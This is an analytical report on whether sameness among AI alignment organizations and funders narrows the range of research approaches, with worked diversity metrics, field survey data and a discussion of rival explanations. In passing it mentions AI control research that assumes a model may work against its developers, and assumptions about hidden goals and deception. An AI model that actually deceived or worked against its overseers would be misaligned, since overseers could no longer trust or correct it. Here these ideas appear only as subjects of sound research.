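# Organizational sameness and the range of research bets in AI alignment

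## What organizational sameness is and why it might narrow research

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. Companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes all do this research, and nobody knows which of their ideas will work. Organizational sameness means that the organizations in a field have similar structures, staffing, funding and standards. It occurs in many fields and isn't necessarily harmful. The worry in alignment is that if similar organizations also pursue the same few ideas, researchers could find out too late that those ideas share a flaw.

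### Who does alignment research and who pays for it

Alignment is part of a wider field called technical AI safety. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey from Arb Research, sorts papers and posts from that field into several dozen research agendas. Most of these are what this report calls approaches, meaning lines of research with their own account of how to make AI safe. Researchers in interpretability, for example, try to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations. In debate, AI systems argue against each other, on the theory that a true claim is easier to defend convincingly than a false one. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be working against them and look for procedures that still get useful work out of it. The review's compilers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so the review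 is better for finding out what research exists than for judging how good that research is.

Much of the work happens inside the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The review counts more than 500 full-time staff in "iterative alignment" alone, which means adjusting a model's behavior by further training on its outputs. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that all of technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they rest on different definitions of the field. The review's count would include someone who trains a commercial chatbot to follow instructions, while the other estimate may not.

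Outside the companies, nonprofits such as FAR.AI and Redwood Research employ their own researchers, and university groups work on many of the same problems. Governments have also entered the field. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. The field was once much smaller and more centralized, so anyone who says it is losing variety has to identify when it had more. According to *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, was for a very long time the central point for anyone with an alignment approach.

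Companies pay for their own alignment teams. Most other funding comes from philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, as by far the biggest funder. Several funders often support the same organization. For example, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI lists Coefficient Giving first, followed by Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two others.

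### How organizations come to resemble each other

Isomorphism is sociologists' term for the process by which organizations in one field grow alike. In the standard account, from 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell revisited Max Weber's argument that bureaucracy spreads because it is efficient and traps people in an "iron cage." They thought that organizations were still growing alike but that efficiency no longer explained it. The abstract to a later reprint, *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), describes the paradox that rational people make their organizations more similar as they try to change them. DiMaggio and Powell named three mechanisms behind this growing similarity.

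Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by those an organization depends on, such as a government that writes rules or a funder that sets conditions. This pressure can be informal. An example from alignment is Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's September 2026 call for founders of new AI safety organizations, which lists the initiatives Coefficient wants to fund.

In mimetic isomorphism, an organization that cannot tell which practice works copies one that others already respect, which at least looks defensible. Lightcone Commons, a grant-allocation platform that its founder announced in July 2026, set out to match nearly every feature of the older Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, though with some steps redesigned to save time.

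Normative isomorphism works through professions. People who trained in the same places and belong to the same networks bring the same ideas about the problem and what a good solution looks like to whichever employer hires them. BlueDot Impact began in 2022 by training people in AI safety and now also pays people to move into the field, so it can shape both what newcomers learn and who gets to stay.

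These examples, all from Manifund, illustrate pressure on organizations to resemble one another. None shows a research group changing its agenda because of that pressure, and the Lightcone case concerns how to hand out grants rather than what to study. *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, by Leicht, makes a more direct claim about policy work. It argues that very few funders, with the same ideas about what makes a good organization, decided which AI safety policy groups to start, and that a few talent pipelines supplied the staff. Leicht considers this early phase a success and homogeneity a by-product of it. This is one writer's interpretation, and it concerns policy organizations rather than research groups.

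There are theoretical reasons to expect the same in alignment. DiMaggio and Powell linked isomorphism to centralized resources, ambiguous goals, uncertain technology and professionalization. Alignment has a dominant philanthropic funder, an aim that researchers define in different ways, and methods that nobody can yet test on the systems that matter most. But these links began as hypotheses, and the 1983 paper tested none of the eleven it proposed, according to AcaWiki's *The iron cage revisited*.

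Later work partly supports this account. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* examined how buyers in 539 corporate acquisitions between 1988 and 1993 chose an investment bank to advise them. Buyers copied others by choosing banks that many firms used, banks that firms with certain traits used, or banks whose earlier deals seemed to have gone well. Under uncertainty, they copied common choices more and, to some extent, copied particular kinds of firm more. Uncertainty did not increase copying based on results, which occurred only when the results were very conspicuous. Alignment has few conspicuous successes to copy, so if the finding carries over from merger advice, which is far from certain, alignment organizations would tend to copy whatever is common or prestigious.

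The same study also suggests that imitation can produce diversity. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, adds competition to the three 1983 mechanisms and argues that all four can make organizations less alike as well as more alike. Power makes institutions alike only if the powerful party wants them to be alike and can impose it. Colonial governments, for instance, built institutions abroad that differed sharply from those at home. Research funders can also use their power to encourage difference. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, intended to support work and conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside the leading companies. Whether concentrated funding makes research more or less alike therefore depends on what the funder wants and on whether grantees can tell.

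### Bets, portfolios and deep uncertainty

A research bet is money and people committed to one approach before anyone knows whether it works. A research portfolio is all the bets a field holds at one time, with the share of effort in each. The alignment field has a portfolio whether or not anyone designed it, because each organization has chosen something to work on.

Whether a narrow portfolio is a mistake depends on what people know. An insurer who covers ten thousand houses can set prices without knowing which will burn, because it has a good idea of how many will. Alignment researchers are in a worse position, because experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. Decision theorists call this deep uncertainty. Experts also disagree about what the problems are. The website that accompanies the Arb Research survey, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety,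 2025* (2025), sorts agendas by the core problems they might address, and labels its list of problems as one particular view of the field. It links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, but only 6 to corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown. A reader who holds that view might call this a serious imbalance, while one who expects corrigibility to come easily would see nothing wrong.

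When organizations are deeply uncertain about what works, their agreement is weak evidence that they have found the best approach, since they may have copied it from each other. Johnson argues in *The Responsible AI Cage* that sameness also hinders learning in "responsible AI", the neighboring field concerned with how organizations adopt AI. When every organization does roughly the same thing, he argues, the field has no contrast to learn from and may not notice that the common practice has stopped working. He calls his own evidence anecdotal. The argument is plausible for alignment too, but an alignment group usually has to produce experiments or proofs that others can attack, while a responsible AI office can publish a statement of principles and stop there.

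### Three kinds of variety

People often mean different things by variety in alignment. One meaning is variety in organizational form: legal status, size, governance, sources of money, hiring, and rules about what to publish. A heterodox organization is one whose structure, funding or assumptions differ from what is usual in the field. Another meaning is variety in research approaches. The boundaries between approaches are loose. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* groups work into one agenda because it shares methods, aims, or sometimes just leaders and collaborators.

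The remaining kind of variety is in the approaches' assumptions, meaning what has to be true for each approach to succeed. It is the hardest kind to see from outside. For example, the website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists many assumptions behind inference-time steering, in which researchers alter a model's internal representations while it runs, without retraining it. These include that the model develops no hidden goals of its own during training, that deceiving people without practice is hard, and that the model's concepts are broadly human. Several of these would also matter to other approaches.

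Researchers on a small agenda called High-Actuation Spaces point out that interpretability and much other alignment work share an even deeper assumption, that AI will keep running on linear algebra on graphics chips. If later AI ran on something quite different, such as hardware modeled on the brain, today's steering methods would not transfer, and neither would probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read a model's internal states. Many separate projects therefore depend on such a change not happening, even if it is unlikely.

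Organizations can be nearly identical in structure, funding, and hiring and still make very different research bets. Suppose that Alder and Birch are both nonprofits in Berkeley with twenty staff each. They have the same main funder, nearly identical boards, and new hires from the same fellowship. But Alder trains models to debate each other, while Birch proves theorems about how an AI system could rewrite itself without losing its original goals.

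Now suppose that Cedar is a team of eighty inside a large company, which funds it from revenue and publishes little of its work. Dogwood is four academics at a public university who are funded by government grants and publish everything. Cedar builds probes that detect lying, while Dogwood steers models away from dangerous behavior. The two organizations have hardly anything in common, and their methods differ. But both methods depend on a model's internal states containing concepts that people can recognize, in places where the tools can find them. If a later system represents the world in an alien way, both methods are likely to fail for the same reason.

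### The worry as a chain of claims

The worry about organizational sameness is really four claims, one leading to the next:

1. Alignment organizations become alike.
2. Organizations that are alike choose similar research.
3. Similar research fails together.
4. The loss from failing together outweighs what sameness buys.

Each can be true or false whatever the truth of the others, and each calls for its own evidence.

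Showing that alignment organizations become alike requires evidence of change over time. A list of features they share in 2026 would not be enough, because they may have started out alike.

Alder and Birch are a counterexample to any strict version of the claim that similar organizations choose similar research. Such cases can occur because, as Boxenbaum explains in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, organizations may separate their formal structure from their work, so that outsiders see the expected form even when the work does not follow from it. The field's history also suggests that funders do not simply dictate research. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces 323 events, 129 actors and 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, and finds that money and research attention rarely align, with one tending to follow the other by years. A long delay could still hide a real influence.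 Research can also converge for reasons unrelated to organizational form. People who start far apart sometimes reach the same question because each has found that everything else depends on it. Funding stranger organizations would not address the cause of that convergence.

Whether similar research fails together depends on its failure modes, the conditions under which an approach has a real chance of failing to provide safety. Failures are correlated when several approaches tend to fail under the same conditions. Two teams working on interpretability might fail separately, one because of a bad dataset and the other because its tool stops working on larger models. Cedar and Dogwood might fail together even though their methods differ. Surface similarity is therefore an uncertain guide to shared risk.

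The last claim is about whether the harms of sameness outweigh its benefits. Sameness makes it easier to compare results between groups, and a field that spread its few hundred researchers over every conceivable idea might finish none of them. A funder could believe that the organizations are alike, that their research is alike, and that it would all fail under the same conditions, and still decline to fund a rival approach because the only available candidates were weak.

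## How to measure the variety of alignment research

Anyone who claims that alignment research is too narrow needs a measurement that others can check. This takes four steps: choosing a unit to count (such as people, money, papers or projects), sorting the units into categories, calculating each category's share, and judging how different the categories are. Calculating the shares is simple, and most disagreements come from the other three steps.

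### Choosing a unit and categories

Each unit has a drawback. Money is a natural unit for a funder, but companies rarely publish what they spend on a particular line of research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) tried to list public funding for each agenda. It gives exact figures for small groups, such as $74,000 for a team called Simplex, but only "Millions" for interpretability as a whole. The following year's review dropped funding totals. Staff numbers are easier to estimate, although many researchers divide their time between approaches. Papers are the easiest to count, but one may take two weeks and another two years, and some teams publish very little. Projects vary in size even more than papers do.

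Researchers don't agree on a list of categories either. The 2025 edition of the same review first divides research by whether it looks inside a model ("white-box") or only at its behavior ("black-box"). Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups research by the stages of building a system, with headings for assessing risk, specifying a system's purpose, designing it and verifying it. Interpretability is a large branch of the first scheme but could fall under several headings in the second. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher, uses categories such as value learning and scalable oversight, and the author warns of a likely bias toward familiar areas.

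Even the boundary of the field is a matter of judgment. The Emerging Technology Observatory uses a classifier to find safety research among English-language AI articles. It says in *How we define AI safety tools* that no objective definition exists and that readers should treat its numbers as estimates. Someone who wants the field to look varied can split a big category into ten small ones, so it is best to fix the categories before counting and to report the result under more than one scheme.

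### From shares to an effective number

Andrew Stirling, a science policy researcher, divides diversity into three components. Variety, in his narrow sense, is the number of categories. Balance is how evenly the units are spread across them. Disparity is how different the categories are from each other. A field with twenty approaches has plenty of variety. But it has little balance if 95 percent of its researchers work on one approach, and little disparity if all twenty are versions of the same idea.

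The effective number of approaches combines variety and balance. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares, then:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

If a field has five approaches with 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent of its researchers, the squared shares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.415. One divided by 0.415 is about 2.4, so the field is about as concentrated as one with 2.4 approaches of equal size.

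Now suppose the two largest approaches rest on the same assumption, so it makes sense to count them as one approach with an 80 percent share. The sum of squares rises to 0.655 and the effective number falls to about 1.5, even though nobody has changed jobs and only the analyst's categories are different.

Merging is crude, because two approaches usually share some assumptions and not others. The Rao-Stirling index, named after Stirling and the statistician C. R. Rao, allows for degrees of difference:

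Δ = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ, summed over every pair of different approaches i and j, with each pair counted in both orders

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between two approaches, from 0 (the same in every way that matters) to 1 (nothing in common). The index is the average distance between two researchers picked at random, where two people on the same approach have a distance of 0. If all five approaches in the example are completely different, Δ is 0.585. If the distance between the two largest is 0.2, Δ falls to 0.393. The formula 1/(1 − Δ) converts the index back into an effective number, which is 2.4 in the first case and about 1.6 in the second.

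The hard part is estimating the distances between approaches. An analyst could ask experts, compare which papers researchers cite, or count the assumptions the approaches share. These methods can give different answers. In the example, raising the distance between the two largest approaches from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the effective number from 1.6 to 1.9, so the distances are worth publishing along with the result.

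The same method works for organizational forms. The four invented organizations from the previous section are Alder and Birch, nonprofits with twenty staff each; Cedar, a company team of eighty; and Dogwood, a group of four academics. By staff, the shares are 65 percent in a company, 32 percent in nonprofits and 3 percent in a university, which gives an effective number of 1.9 forms. Sorting the same people by research approach gives 2.1. If each organization counts equally, the results are 2.7 forms and 4 approaches. Besides legal form, an analyst could sort organizations by governance, publication rules or main source of money, and a field that looks varied on one of these may look uniform on another.

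### What the papers show

The most detailed recent data come from the 2025 edition of the review. Its compilers collected more than 3,000 links from research archives, forums, newsletters and conference pages. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, they used language models to filter and pre-sort the links, found that the models missed things, and then reclassified the papers by hand. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, someone from the company AE Studio pointed out that the review still listed three of the company's outputs with the right links but invented titles.

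The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety does not give an effective number, but anyone can calculate one from the table of agendas on its website. Without the rows for individual companies, the table has 74 agendas and 772 paper entries. Some papers may appear more than once, because the review allowed work to be listed under several agendas.

| Unit | Categories | Number of categories | Effective number |
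|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Agendas | 74 | 42 |
| Papers | Top-level sections | 7 | 4.5 |
| Papers | Difficulty of the case the agenda is meant for | 3 | 2.7 |
| Staff, lowest estimates | Agendas with a staff estimate | 64 | 9 |

The field doesn't look concentrated when measured by number of papers. The largest agenda, attacking current models to see how they misbehave, has 57 papers, or 7 percent of the total. The next largest are sparse coding, a method for splitting a model's internal activity into separate features, with 44, and tests of what models can do, with 34.

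The seven sections are less even. Black-box work has 29 percent of the entries, white-box work 26 percent and evaluations 24 percent. Theory and multi-agent research have about 8 percent each. Approaches that would make AI safe by construction have less than 2 percent. Whether evaluations belong in the count is debatable. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* described them as "Arguably not itself safety work but a useful input." Without them, the effective number of sections drops from 4.5 to 3.5.

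The third row of the table is a rough attempt to measure assumptions. The compilers labeled most agendas by whether the work is aimed at an average case, a pessimistic case or a worst case. Among entries with a label, 49 percent belong to average-case agendas, 25 percent to pessimistic ones and 26 percent to worst-case ones. This is some evidence that not everyone in the field is betting on alignment being fairly easy. But the labels are the compilers' best guesses, and two worst-case approaches can still depend on the same assumption.

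Labels can also hide shared assumptions. For instance, inference-time steering and inoculation prompting are separate agendas. In inoculation prompting, researchers ask for mild misbehavior during training so that the model doesn't generalize from it to worse behavior. Yet Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) and Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) list word-for-word the same assumptions, including that alignment is a superficial feature. Nearly the same list appears in the 2024 edition under iterative alignment, where the compilers say they imputed it. So the overlap may partly reflect a reused list rather than the researchers' own beliefs.

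Merging those two agendas leaves the effective number at 42, because each has only four papers. Merging large agendas changes it far more. If an analyst merged all fourteen white-box agendas on the assumption that they all depend on people being able to recognize what they find inside a model, the effective number would fall from 42 to 12. That assumption is probably too strong for some of them, such as the study of how training data affect behavior. Determining whether the main approaches would fail together requires evidence about how they fail, which a count of papers can't provide.

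### Counts of staff and organizations

The fall from 42 to 9 in the last row of the table is mostly due to iterative alignment. Its two agendas have 18 papers, about 2 percent of the total. But the compilers estimate that it has more than 500 staff, mostly in companies' post-training teams. That would be about 30 percent of all staff if every other agenda has the lowest number in its estimated range. Nine agendas have no staff estimate and are left out of the calculation.

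The 9 is therefore a rough figure. Even without iterative alignment, the lowest estimates add up to more than 1,100 people, almost twice the field growth analysis's total of 600. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, and the compilers may have counted many people under several agendas. Still, the comparison shows that papers can be a very poor measure of effort inside companies.

Unpublished work makes variety even harder to measure. The review lists 21 public outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 12 for OpenAI, 6 for Meta, and none for xAI or the Chinese companies. A zero doesn't show that nobody there does safety research. A company could have a large team working on an unusual approach, or could have quietly moved everyone onto the same approach, and a count of papers would miss both.

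Sorting the papers that companies do publish is also difficult, and choices about which papers to include and how to label them can determine which topic appears largest. One classification of papers by company safety teams was compiled by searching titles for keywords and looking for papers linked from company websites. A reader objected that it missed interpretability papers and counted almost any post-training paper that mentioned aligning something as work on human feedback. The compilers accepted that their search was limited, but declined to add the missing papers because that would have treated the companies inconsistently.

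Lists of organizations have different problems. The estimate of 600 staff comes from a list that assigns each of 70 organizations a single research category. All 40 people listed at Anthropic therefore count as interpretability researchers, although the company publishes on many other topics. About a third of all staff are in a "miscellaneous" category. The effective number of approaches is about 5 if that category counts as one approach, and about 11 if each organization in it counts as a separate approach. The list also leaves people out. It gives 10 staff for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, but a researcher there put the number at about 18 and noted that many Chinese groups were missing from the list.

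A longer list of people isn't necessarily more useful. Rice's *AI Watch*, which tracks people and organizations associated with AI safety, had recorded 9,061 positions by June 2024, but 8,928 of them had no subject label and only 49 were labeled "technical research." Readers can use the site to trace where people have worked, but not to see how they divide their effort among approaches.

### The divide between AI safety and AI ethics

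In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) also tried to measure how separate safety and ethics research are within the wider field. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 papers left, about 45 percent matched only safety keywords, 46 percent only ethics keywords, and 9 percent both.

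The effective number of these three groups is about 2.4, but the distances between them are more interesting. Roytburg and Miller built a co-authorship network of authors with at least two papers, and report that 83 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same category. They also report that 17 percent of safety-ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 percent when they assigned the labels at random.

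The divide seems real, though some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two communities, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 53 percent with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from the co-authorship network as a whole and has little to do with safety and ethics. Also, 51 percent of the authors in the network matched both sets of keywords across their papers, so about half don't belong neatly to either side.

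Roytburg and Miller want the two communities to merge their methods and share benchmarks. Separation also has an advantage for variety, because groups that rarely work together are less likely to copy each other's mistakes, but each may miss useful ideas from the other. Much of the ethics research is also about whose values a system should serve, which is a different question from how to make it do what its developers and users intend, so a high variety score across both communities would be a poor measure of how many alignment approaches there are.

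Analysts could use the same network method to estimate distances between alignment approaches, but co-authorship shows only who works together. Cedar and Dogwood would look far apart by this measure despite their shared assumption.

### Has variety risen or fallen?

The available data don't show whether alignment research has become more varied. The 2025 review has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, but it says both that the field grew and that the search was more thorough. Each entry also took about twice as long as the year before. A more thorough search would likely find more links and more agendas even if researchers had not changed what they work on.

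The categories changed as well. In 2024, the main division was between understanding models and controlling them. In 2025, the compilers replaced it with categories for black-box and white-box work and added sections on multi-agent research, better training data and several other topics. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety describes the new taxonomy as specific to that year. Effective numbers for 2024 and 2025 would therefore be based on different categories, so the difference between the two numbers would have no clear meaning.

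The staff estimates are no better for tracking change over time. The compilers estimated that more than 1,000 people worked on iterative alignment in 2024 and more than 500 in 2025. Half of them are unlikely to have left while the companies were expanding, so the change is probably in the estimate. Over the same period, the figure for attacks on current models went from 10–50 to more than 100, and the figure for sparse coding went from 10–50 to 50–100. Both areas may well have grown, but neither change shows whether the field became more or less concentrated. A fair comparison would require someone to search for papers from several years in the same way and sort them all into one set of categories.

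Even a reliably measured rise in the number of approaches would not show that variety had grown, because researchers can become more concentrated in a few approaches while the number rises. Suppose a field begins with five approaches of equal size, so its effective number is 5. A few years later it has ten, but one of them has 64 percent of the researchers and the other nine have 4 percent each. The effective number has fallen to about 2.4, even though the number of approaches has doubled.

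Relying on the effective number alone is the opposite mistake, because very small approaches have little influence on it. If twenty new approaches, each with half a percent of the researchers, joined the field in the first example, the total number of approaches would rise from five to twenty-five, but the effective number would rise only from 2.4 to 3.0. A funder who wants to keep unusual ideas alive might care a great deal about those twenty. Shares can also mislead when a field is growing. If the field doubles from 300 researchers to 600 while an approach's share falls from 5 percent to 3 percent, that approach still grows from 15 people to 18.

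## Do similar organizations cause similar research?

Counting research approaches can show that researchers have converged, but not why. If nonprofits that share a funder and a hiring network also study the same few topics, the funder and the network may have caused this, or their researchers may all have read the same convincing paper.

### Rival explanations and what they predict

One rival explanation is that researchers converge because the evidence favors some approaches. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, for example, argues that progress in alignment will probably come from experiments and tinkering, because almost all progress in deep learning, the technique behind current AI, has come that way rather than from sophisticated theory. On this view, elaborate mathematical proofs are a poor bet.

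Another explanation for similar research is that capable models made new experiments possible. Nobody could test whether a chatbot misleads its users until chatbots could hold a conversation. Researchers may also expect very powerful AI soon and therefore prefer projects that produce results quickly. Or they may tend to choose tractable problems that yield results within a few months, regardless of where they work.

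Each explanation predicts something that the others don't:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Similar organizations | When a group's funder, staff or structure changes for unrelated reasons, its research changes too, while similar groups without such a change carry on as before |
| Evidence | Researchers in very different organizations take up an approach after a good result and leave it after a bad one |
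| Capable models | New work starts soon after a model becomes available, and starts first among people with access to it |
| Short timelines | Colleagues in one organization choose differently if they expect powerful AI at different dates, and slow projects return when forecasts lengthen |
| Tractable problems | People drop problems that yield nothing, even if they don't need a funder's or employer's approval |

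Several of these explanations can be true at once, and some are hard to separate. For example, a good result is evidence for an approach, but it also makes the next result easier to get. To tell whether evidence or tractability guides researchers, an analyst would need a case where they were making steady progress on something and then learned that it didn't matter. They should leave if evidence guides them, but many will stay if tractability does.

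Access to models also depends partly on the type of organization. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that less than a decade ago, a university could afford the few graphics chips needed to train a language model. Today's largest models are far beyond most universities' budgets. If company teams all run experiments on such models while academics write theory, either access to the models or the type of employer could explain the difference.

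### The funding shocks of 2022 and 2024

The best test would be a change in funding that had nothing to do with research. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund comes close, because its money disappeared for reasons unrelated to the merits of any alignment approach. The fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire. Many of its grants went to AI safety and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The fund dissolved after his exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022.

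Unfortunately for anyone studying the effects, OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days later.

This overlap complicates the most relevant data. *From Paperclips to Bombs* examined 884 posts about AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. The posts came from LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. The researchers read a sample closely and found two ways of talking about risk. "Abstract" posts concern future threats, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals. "Tangible" posts concern harm from current systems, such as criminals using them to write malware. The researchers then wrote 32 example sentences for each type and used a program to sort the posts by their similarity to these examples. Discussion on the forum shifted toward tangible risks after ChatGPT's release, and a little further after GPT-4's release.

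The Future Fund opened in early 2022 and collapsed around the time ChatGPT was released, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two events. Still, two details suggest the models were the more likely cause. The further shift after GPT-4's release in March 2023 didn't coincide with the collapse of another major funder. Also, most authors wrote about both kinds of risk rather than splitting into camps, which looks more like people changing their focus than one funded group replacing another.

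Neither detail settles the question. Grants that the fund had already paid could have run out months later, around the time GPT-4 appeared. Forum posts are also an indirect measure of research, since someone might post about malware but work on theorems about superintelligence.

A better test would compare groups that depended on the Future Fund with similar groups that didn't, since both had access to ChatGPT but only the first lost funding. Suppose theory made up 40 percent of the work in both sets of groups in mid-2022, and two years later it made up 15 percent in the groups that lost funding and 30 percent in the others. The 10-point drop in the second set could be due to new models, new results or shorter timelines. The additional 15-point drop in the first set would be an estimate of the effect of losing funding. That estimate would be trustworthy only if theory's share of the work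 had been changing at the same rate in both sets before the fund collapsed. The analyst would also have to follow people whose groups closed as well as those whose groups survived. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for alignment.

The 2024 shock is less useful as evidence. In June of that year, Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money, withdrew from several areas, including the welfare of invertebrates and the possible moral status of digital minds. Most of the main alignment approaches kept their funding, so we can learn little from the withdrawal about whether money determines which of them researchers choose. Research on digital minds also continued. Anthropic announced a program on the welfare of AI models ten months later, which suggests that research on a topic can continue after its main funder leaves if another organization wants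 it.

So it isn't clear whether either shock changed alignment research. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that money and research attention often change years apart, which means even a careful study could miss an effect if it covered only a year or two.

### How a community passes on its ideas

There is no good natural experiment, so most of the evidence comes from people who have observed the field or work in it. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how the AI safety community forms and maintains itself. It treats the community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and looks at four places where members develop and spread ideas: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

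Their introduction describes an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group and reads books such as *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's account of the risks of AI that surpasses people. The student takes a job building language models and spends free time reading forum posts about how to make the models safer.

If many people follow this path, the result is what DiMaggio and Powell call normative isomorphism, which can occur even when employers have different structures. If Alder and Cedar, the invented nonprofit and company team, hired from the same campus groups, they might make the same research bets despite their different boards and funding sources. In that case, hiring from elsewhere might make their research more varied, but changing their legal form would not.

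A shared text can also make research similar. Roytburg and Miller trace much of technical safety research to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that set out five research problems, including how to supervise systems on tasks that people struggle to check. Researchers could take up those problems without copying anyone's organization.

Ahmed and colleagues explain how such influence could work, but they can't show how much of the convergence it caused, because they studied one community in depth and did not study others in the same way. Particle physicists also share textbooks, conferences and career paths, so it would take a comparison to show that sharing these narrows research more in AI safety than in other fields. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites the study as pointing to a risk of monoculture, which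 is a weaker claim than that a monoculture exists. Ahmed has also interviewed people who work on alignment, but the announcement of a talk, Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), described those findings as preliminary.

There is somewhat more direct evidence that training affects which methods people use. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research that collects data directly from people, such as interviews and behavioral experiments. The experts valued qualitative and mixed methods highly, yet the field seldom uses them. Views of research on people differed by discipline, which the paper attributes largely to unfamiliarity and different ideas of what counts as knowledge. This fits the claim that people stick to what they were taught, but the evidence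 is self-reported, and few of the main alignment approaches depend on interviews.

### The argument that easy problems win

The best-known argument for the tractability explanation is *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mostly on theory. He compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

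Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results, so he continues, and funders keep paying him because they can see progress. If this happens many times, most of the field will be working on easier problems. Wentworth admits that the easier problems might also be the right ones, since the process would favor them whether or not they were.

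He adds that some people glimpse the central difficulty, see no way to start on it, and turn to something easier before thinking it through. They justify the choice afterwards.

Two other parts of his argument do concern organizations. He suggests that the head of a company racing to build advanced AI will adopt the views of whichever safety thinker seems most compatible with racing. He also blames recruitment, saying that effective altruist student clubs have been the main route into alignment and mostly attract undergraduates who lack the technical background to make progress on the hardest problems. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and let them form a mostly separate community.

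Wentworth assumes that the field has chosen the wrong problems and links to other essays that argue for this. Many readers disputed that premise. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that much of what Wentworth criticizes is sensible prioritization, and that he was wrong about the technical background of participants in MATS, a research training program. A second reviewer found his account of recruitment and of people turning away from hard problems insightful, but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity.

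A commenter in the original thread raised a deeper objection, comparing Wentworth to older language researchers who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real understanding. That superficial-looking work led to much more capable systems, and several of the most important papers drew little attention when they appeared. Wentworth replied that his complaint was that the bad alignment research was the most popular, not that there was so much of it, since every field has bad research. He also conceded that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Interpretability is one of the field's largest areas, so his complaint covers less of the field than the post suggests.

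Another reply pointed out that theorists have few ways to tell whether they are getting closer to something useful, whereas experimenters get regular corrections from their results. On this view, people leave theory because they can't tell good work from bad, which is a better reason than lack of nerve. A further comment blamed MIRI, which had promoted much of the theoretical work. When MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that anything similar was doomed. If so, one organization's pessimism turned people away from a whole family of approaches, even though nobody had shown that all of them would fail.

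Someone could separate these possibilities by following researchers who don't need grants, such as tenured professors and people who support themselves. If they abandon hard problems as quickly as grant-funded researchers do, funders are probably not the main cause. If they persist longer, funding largely explains what happens in Wentworth's story about Alice and Bob.

### The claim that funders prefer what they know

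One critic, who had led an AI policy group and objected to how funders judged it, reviewed the public profiles of grantmaking staff at five large funders of AI safety. He found only a handful of people with any experience in philanthropy or nonprofits outside effective altruism, and none who seemed to have worked as a grantmaker outside it. He argued that without written criteria, such teams may favor work that feels familiar, and that they get little feedback because nobody can observe whether a grant reduced the risk of catastrophe.

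The profiles are reasonable evidence that the teams have similar backgrounds, but they don't show that the teams choose similar research. His complaints were about policy grants, where he thought funders preferred research to advocacy. Former alignment researchers might even be better than experienced foundation staff at recognizing an unusual technical idea.

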